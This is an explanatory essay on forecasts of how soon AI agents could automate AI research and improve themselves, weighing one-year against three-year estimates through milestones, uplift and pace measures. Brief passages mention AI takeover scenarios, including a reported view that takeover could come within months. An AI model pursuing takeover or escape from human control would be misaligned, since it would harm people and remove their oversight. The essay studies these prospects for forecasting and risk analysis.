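# One year or three: how soon AI agents could take over AI research and improve themselves

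## What the one-year and three-year claims say

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord points out that Good only implies the repetition, in which each machine builds the next. Good's premises don't specify how long each round takes or how much better each machine is than the last, so they are compatible with an explosion, a modest speed-up, or gains that soon dwindle.

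As of late 2026, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use their own models to help build the next ones. Forecasters disagree on whether systems that can do all of that work without human researchers are about one year away, about three years away, or much further off. Part of this disagreement is about evidence, and part is only apparent, because people use the same word for different events.

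### The work that AI would take over

AI research starts with an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its mistakes. Researchers write the code and test the idea on small models first, because a full training run, in which a large model learns from data on thousands of chips for weeks or months, is too expensive to use on an untested idea. Ideas that work on small models go into a large run. The company then evaluates the new model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and in trials by its own staff, and uses the results to help decide what to try next.

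The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a quantitative forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It splits the skills in this loop into coding and "research taste". Coding skill determines how fast a team can set up an experiment. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The split matters because chips for experiments are scarce, so a company that could code any experiment in a minute would still have to decide which ones to run.

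An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. For example, an agent told to "find out why this training run became unstable" might read the logs, write and run tests, and produce a fix. A program that completes an engineer's line of code is much less agentic. In fully agentic research, agents would carry out the whole research process, with no person choosing the problem, rescuing a stuck experiment or deciding what a result means.

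AI agents had not taken over Anthropic's AI research as of autumn 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people still in control and most of the benefit coming from models used as research assistants, with some signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

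"Self-improving" is less clearly defined. The Indian Express uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he counts building a new system as well as editing an old one. People who agree on the facts about Anthropic can therefore disagree about whether self-improvement has begun, because it has by Ord's definition but not by the newspaper's.

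### Four milestones

Forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by naming specific events. The earliest is the arrival of the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone extends the test from coding to all of research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An SAR differs from the automated coder in having good judgement about experiments. Most of the argument about one year or three concerns this milestone.

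Both tests compare AI alone with people alone, so a company could have an automated coder and still benefit from keeping its engineers. The AI Futures Project's looser description from 2025, that a SAR makes "all human researchers obsolete", goes further than the test itself. In the 2025 version, the automated coder may use at most 5% of the company's computing power, and the SAR's research judgement at most 1%.

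Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, comes next. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate white-collar work in general. In 2025, the AI Futures Project made this concrete by describing a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, though it would not have to do them all at once.

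Superintelligence, the last of the four, has no agreed threshold. The AI Futures Project sets it at twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best human scored 3 points above the median professional on some scale of ability, superintelligence would begin 6 points above the best human. Nobody has such a scale for most kinds of work, so the definition is more a rough idea of the size of the gap than a test anyone could run.

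None of these milestones marks AI seizing political or physical control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several events that people confuse when they talk about "timelines": an AI with some capability, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, a point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and human extinction. A forecast of a SAR in 2027 is about research, and drawing conclusions from it about the later events requires further arguments.

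### Four measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's December 2025 figures for Opus 4.5, which newer models have long since passed. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, so the result depends heavily on the success rate required. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, writing that month, could not say whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of a hundred years.

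A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The useful quantity is usually the rate of change. If a company's best model gained 10 points last year and 19 points this year, its progress on the index is running at 1.9 times the earlier rate. (The points are invented. The ratio is METR's estimate for Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.)

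Uplift is how many times as productive a person or team is with AI as without it. A researcher who finishes in one week what would otherwise take three has an uplift of 3. Someone who gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead extrapolate uplift minus one, so that no help counts as 0. When uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 to 3, uplift minus one doubles twice, from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

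An uplift figure depends heavily on whose work it covers and which part of that work. Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times as fast. The same work then takes 0.55 of a week, so the researcher's overall uplift is about 1.8, although the coding uplift is 10. Anthropic says its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR staff member giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, does not take this to mean 8 times as much research. He estimates that it implies an uplift for researchers of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming, among other things, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

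The pace multiplier is how fast a company's AI improves, whatever the cause, relative to an earlier reference rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to make as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before October 2025. Two years' progress in one year is a pace multiplier of 2.

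People confuse uplift with pace more than any other pair of terms here. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models improved at about twice the old rate. Employees may overrate the help they get. But even if they were right, the models would not improve 12 times as fast, because experiments also need chips and later improvements may take more effort than earlier ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues attribute a pace multiplier of 1.7 to AI, and for the same reason they call that a much bigger deal than making every employee 1.7 times as productive.

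### When it arrives, and how fast it goes afterwards

"One year" and "three years" also appear as estimates of takeoff length, which is the time from one milestone to another. This is separate from the arrival date, which depends on the time from today to a milestone. Someone can expect a late arrival and a fast takeoff, and the best-known estimates of takeoff length combined the two.

The one-year and three-year claims come from Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 as the date for human-level AI in Davidson's model. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100%. He estimated a probability of about 25% that it would take less than one year and about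 50% that it would take less than three, if AI reaches the 100% mark by 2100. He called the numbers "not robust" and published variants.

| Length of takeoff | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if human-level AI needs far less computing power to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% | about 70% |
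| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% | about 90% |

Takeoff is slower in the AI research column because it is measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the general economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of research and speeding up its own development. His guesses for that speed-up ranged from about 1.3 to about 1.8 times at the 20% mark and grew from there. In simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

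The rest depends on how much harder it is to reach 100% than 20%. Davidson's best guess was that 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), with wide uncertainty both ways. The gap might be small, since human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger takes about ten times the computing power to train. Or it might be very large, because machines can take over a big share of work using methods that don't come close to working for the remainder. Davidson's example is that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating all of them.

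These are estimates of what AI could do. Davidson expected actual deployment to take roughly ten years rather than three, assuming the AI does what its developers intend. He expected going from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than one year unless people chose to go slower.

Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and by December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that his model, with newer data, gave arrival dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. That change does not by itself determine how long takeoff would last. In the same month, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than one year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. These percentages are similar to Davidson's, but they do not show that the two forecasts agree, because the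 intervals start and end at different points.

### What kind of date a forecaster is giving

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode, the single most likely year, is often earlier. For example, if a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029, and spreads the other 40% thinly over later decades, their mode is 2027 but their median falls in 2029, and they could honestly report either.

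This confusion has surrounded *AI 2027* since it came out in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, though 2027 remained his most likely year. Other team members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. In a later discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors repeats that it was faster than their median but not their mode. A reply there argues that a scenario built by asking at each step what is most likely to happen next will tend to be too short, because a step that usually takes six months can overrun by years but cannot finish more than six months early.

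"Plausible" is a weaker claim still. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder, since overtaken, had a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2085. He could have called 2027 plausible without expecting it. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave early 2031 as a median for full automation of AI research and mid-2028 as a 25th percentile, then revised the views on reflection. This person would sound like a three-year forecaster if quoted only on the 25th percentile, and like a sceptic if quoted only on the median.

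Median forecasts also change, so a forecast is of little use without the date it was made. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Many forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for a pause. These positions are consistent because they are estimating what the technology allows if development continues, which anyone deciding whether to continue needs to know. But the assumption can determine whether a forecaster considers a SAR likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows down and 10% if companies or governments do, and thinks a slowdown is as likely as not. The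 overall chance is 35%, so the forecaster considers a SAR likely by then without a slowdown, but unlikely overall.

The positions are easiest to compare by their median dates for a SAR, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By that measure, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues hold the one-year path. Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50% but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, which puts him just inside the three-year path.

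| Position in December 2026 | Claim, if nobody slows the work on purpose | What would show it wrong | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year path | A superhuman AI researcher arrives by about the end of 2027. | 2028 begins without one. | How long TED-AI and superintelligence take after that |
| Three-year path | A superhuman AI researcher arrives between 2028 and about the end of 2029. | One arrives in 2027, or 2030 begins without one. | Whether takeoff afterwards lasts months or many years |
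| Longer view | A superhuman AI researcher arrives in the 2030s or later, or present methods never produce one. | One arrives before 2030. | How far AI speeds up research that people still lead |

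## The case for about one year

On 10 November 2026, all six authors said in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also put the chance of TED-AI, which could automate white-collar work in general, at 35–65% before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his quoted by Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

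The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. AI already speeds up AI research noticeably, and the resulting models should speed it up more. Research taste is the main thing AI still lacks, but that has been improving too. The forecast puts AI's research taste at the level of the best humans in 2027, even if progress stops accelerating and continues at its current pace.

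The same group made an earlier version of this argument in April 2025, and much of the dispute about the one-year path is still about that version.

### The argument in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research. They wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last, and gave it two endings, one in which the companies race and one in which they slow down.

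The numbers for 2027 come from a companion piece, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which starts by assuming that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027. This is a stricter milestone than the automated coder. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. For each later stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get there without AI help or more chips. They then divided that time by their estimate of how much the AI available at that stage would speed up the work.

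| Stage | Median date (80% interval) | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 years |
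| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

The step from coder to researcher would take about four years of human work. At 5 times the speed, that work takes about ten months, and at 25 times, about two months. The speed-up rises during the stage, and the simulation's median was 0.3 years, or roughly four months. Four forecasters from the group FutureSearch estimated 0.55 years for the same step.

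The speed-up of 5 is much smaller than the speed-up of about 100 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for coding, because a superhuman coder doesn't help much with the rest of the research loop.

The four-year figure averages several guesses about what a superhuman coder would be missing. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would be missing nothing, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. They gave 55% to a lack of suitable training, which new exercises could supply, such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. Human engineers would need about two years to build these exercises if they took little computing power to run, and about five if training on them took much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle that they thought would also take people about five years to overcome. For example, training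 an AI to do research might need new methods because it is harder to check whether research has contributed anything than whether code passes its tests.

I find two weaknesses here worth separating from the general strangeness of the later numbers.

The stage lengths assume that a superhuman coder arrives by March 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that most obstacles to a SAR in 2027 would also have blocked the coder. Someone who expects the coder in 2030 therefore can't simply add four months to get the date of a SAR. The uncertainty also grows quickly after the SAR. The table's estimate of 95 years has an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years, and a disclaimer from December 2025 says the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The one-year path depends only on the step to a SAR, which is much less uncertain than the later steps.

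### Whether the curve contained its own answer

With median settings, a separate model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2027 or 2028. The model extended METR's time horizon into the future and allowed for a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected that the model built fast growth into its curve.

Suppose the time horizon takes 5 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 50 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite after 50 months, whether it started at one minute or one day. If each doubling took 15% less time, this would happen after 33 months, and if the doubling time were constant, it would never happen. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with noisy measurements, because five doublings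 take 25 months at the constant rate and about 20 months with the 10% reduction.

The AI Futures Project argues that the trend in time horizons will bend upward because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the time horizon has no upper limit. This is a decent reason to expect a bend at some point, but not to think that it has started or that it is sharp enough to bring the date forward by years.

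The group replaced the model in December 2025, and the new one gave a median of 2032 with its standard settings. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, as the old model's treatment of this was too optimistic. Users can also set the time-horizon trend to be exponential or slower. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's output was December 2028, and he later judged that his own looked more accurate.

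By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had accepted much of the general point. They wrote that disagreements about the bend can lead to "vastly different predictions" and that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, where the shape of the curve matters less.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement model tracks effective compute. If a company trains on three times as much computing power and its algorithms get twice as much out of each unit, its effective compute has risen sixfold. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that level.

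For the first part, the authors extend a trend until it reaches the level they associate with an automated coder. They originally used only time horizons, and since August 2026 they have also used coding uplift and company revenue. For the uplift version, Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that uplift minus one was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

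The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every 2 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because one of the models involved was unusually far above the company's trend. He then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its method was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

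The simulation also accounts for two effects that a straight extrapolation leaves out. Chips, electricity, investment and hiring may grow more slowly than they have recently, which would slow the trend, and AI's own contribution to research would speed it up.

Once coding is automated, research taste becomes the main limit. The time from there to a SAR depends on how good AI's taste already is, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding helps a company that is short of chips for experiments. In the last stage, after the SAR, good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In some simulations, taste improves quickly enough that every doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, even with the same chips. In others, it doesn't, and the explosion fizzles out until the company gets more computing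 power.

The authors have since added the time needed to train a new AI before a software improvement can take effect, which reduces the model's chance of a very fast takeoff. Kokotajlo considers it the best model of its kind, but he doesn't trust it all that much on arrival dates, and trusts it even less on takeoff.

### Later, then earlier again

The authors' medians moved by several years in both directions between April 2025 and November 2026.

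| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
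| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates came more from the new forecasting model than from new evidence about AI, while the moves back to earlier dates were based mostly on evidence. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project cited newly tested AI models whose time horizons had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change is a judgement about what the milestone requires and couldn't be derived from benchmark results.

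The team disagreed widely in August, which the medians alone don't show. Brendan Halstead's median for the automated coder was January 2029, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Three months later, all three moved to 2027 for the harder SAR milestone, so Lifland and Halstead moved much further than Kokotajlo did.

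In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events. They estimated in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to be slower than that before counting AI's help with research, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

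An average like this can hide the most important measure, which is uplift. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. In *AI 2027*, uplift drives everything that happens in 2027, so the scenario is not really on schedule if uplift is far behind, even if the data centres are built on time. One of the authors replied that revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

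Nine months after the February grading, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift and pace are different measures, and some real acceleration probably occurred between the two assessments. But the change from 17% of the predicted uplift to five months ahead of schedule is very large, so the November estimate is worth examining closely.

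### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's central estimate of the overall pace is 1.9 times the old rate. Counting only 80% of that 0.9 increase gives an AI-driven pace multiplier of about 1.7, consistent with the one Lifland and colleagues use. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which would put the multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.6 if AI's share is still 80%.

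Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to get from the current pace to a SAR.

| Method | Date for a SAR | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but does not rise. |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 | Staff estimate their uplift accurately, and it grows exponentially. |
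| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | The trend in Anthropic's figures continues. |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the one before. |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 | AI can keep accelerating through better software alone. |
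| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 | The matching runs resemble the real world. |

The six results are close together, and only the staff estimates give a date outside 2027. But this agreement is weaker support than six independent methods would provide, because most of the methods use data about Anthropic and some start from the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of these dates are too early. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

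The straight-line extrapolation is the most persuasive of the methods because it doesn't assume any further acceleration, which also makes it a partial answer to titotal's objection. It puts a SAR eight to ten months away at about twice the old pace, or less than two years away at the old pace. Anyone who accepts that distance has little reason to argue about explosive curves, since even steady progress would cover it in 2027. A sceptic therefore has to argue that models' research taste is further below the best humans' than the authors think, or that it won't keep improving in step with the benchmarks. The method based on index points is more open to titotal's objection because it assumes that each further point of capability raises uplift by more than the last.

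February 2027, the earliest date in the table, comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a multiplier of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the evidence is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it works only if the model got those runs right. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If Anthropic reached its current pace by some other route, the dates from these runs don't apply. The authors looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They also found that the dates become later if the runs must also match a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026.

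Zvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is correct but doubts that one report should have caused so much of it. He thinks anyone who took seriously what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress would have made that shift months before the report. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

### What a doubling time does to the forecast

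The date depends on how quickly the pace multiplier grows as well as on its current value. For example, if AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, the excess grows from 0.7 to about 3.7 in a year, which brings the multiplier to about 4.7. If the excess doubles every 10 months instead, the multiplier is only 2.6 after one year and reaches 4.7 after two. Two forecasters who agree on the current multiplier could therefore disagree about whether it will reach 4.7 at the end of 2027 or the end of 2028.

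The 5 months in this example is Kokotajlo's figure for coding uplift, and the pace multiplier need not grow at the same rate. Multipliers of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November would imply that the part of the multiplier above 1 doubles about every 3.3 months. If the May figure was really 1.3, the doubling time is 4.9 months, and if it was 1.4, 7.4 months. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in the multiplier are small compared with METR's uncertainty about the current pace, so the available estimates are too imprecise to favor either the one-year or the three-year forecast on this point.

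It is also unclear what multiplier would indicate a SAR. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland associated a speed-up of 5 with a superhuman coder and 25 with a SAR. On those figures, even with a 5-month doubling time, a superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the end of 2027 and a SAR only around the start of 2029. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 figures cover only software progress and a SAR in that forecast had to be 30 times as fast as the best human researcher. Still, for a SAR to arrive in 2027, the multiplier would have to grow faster than in this example, or the SAR would have to arrive while the multiplier was well below 25.

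### Others who expect it soon

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, speaking in a personal capacity. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. Zvi reports that Christiano described a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. These statements are more extreme than a forecast of a SAR in 2027 because they concern consequences in the world. They are also weaker in one way, because a reasonable chance may be far below 50%.

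Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That milestone is well beyond a SAR, and the word "naively" suggests she was describing where a trend leads if nothing interferes, rather than giving her own median forecast. Mother Jones reports that even most people worried about extreme risks from AI think these risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

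The recent record of AI forecasts gives the one-year path some indirect support. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months. The AI Futures Project isn't an AI company, and nobody knows whether the same correction applies to a milestone as demanding as a SAR. If it does, a one-year forecast means one to three years.

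## The case for about three years

Forecasters who favor the three-year timeline agree that AI is speeding up AI research. But they expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2028 or 2029 rather than 2027, partly because they think the last tasks left to humans will be the hardest to automate, and partly because the recent acceleration may be smaller or less lasting than it looks.

Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work on a research project almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project takes a tenth of the time, which is an uplift of 10. Without the people, the last tenth doesn't get done, and if it includes noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing, the project may produce nothing useful. Because a SAR has to be good enough at all of the work, a company could have very high uplift for years without having one.

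The evidence on which research tasks still need people is mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. It also cites work in which AI beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Such prediction is part of research taste, so the tasks left to people aren't simply the ones that need judgement.

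### Who expects it, and when

Zvi's November 2026 forecast falls just inside this path. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody had slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. But he thinks dismissing superintelligence in 2027 is a clear mistake.

OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by then. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, describes the same roadmap, which starts with automated research "interns", a stage OpenAI says it has since reached, and leads to a fully automated workforce about two years after he wrote. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and the milestone is looser than a SAR, because a system could further progress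 in deep learning while OpenAI still preferred its human researchers.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They extrapolated from METR's time horizon, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan's co-authors are an unusually broad group for this subject, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

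The same trend that gives some people a one-year date can give a three-year date to someone who wants research agents to be fairly reliable. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. In December 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. If that doubles every three months, it would reach 500 hours in August 2027. At an 80% success rate, the same model's time horizon was 27 minutes, which would reach 500 hours in mid-2028 at the same pace.

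The paper says an intelligence explosion is possible but does not predict one at that point. It estimates that if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, one leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI could generate per day by about 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work. The result is 20 million researchers, which could be too high or too low by about a factor of ten.

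Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation and slow processes could all hold back recursive self-improvement. Training runs, for example, can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would hold back progress, and they had no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They concluded that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion but were probably approaching it.

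After METR's November report, some people with moderate views moved to earlier dates. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Redwood Research's earlier post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering by early 2027, a much smaller effect than doubling overall progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and sees METR's report as a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, which leaves a two in three chance that it takes longer, though superintelligence is a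 much later milestone than a SAR.

### Whether the acceleration will last

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) itself gives some reason for caution. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

80,000 Hours describes Toby Ord's alternative reading of the public benchmark scores. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the pace from about 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.4 times. Shlegeris replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion. Zvi adds that a one-off jump is a reasonable interpretation of the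 public models alone, but that newer internal models have continued on the steeper line.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has an explanation that doesn't require a jump. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models learn by reinforcement, attempting many problems and adjusting according to which attempts succeed. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Epoch AI's index fits this account, since the best model across the industry has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 before, with no second acceleration.

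METR counters, according to 80,000 Hours' summary, that a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. OpenAI's history weakens this argument, because its faster pace persisted long after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. A change of method can evidently speed up progress for a long time. In 2027, a late change of method would leave Anthropic on its new straight line, while AI-driven research should make the line steeper.

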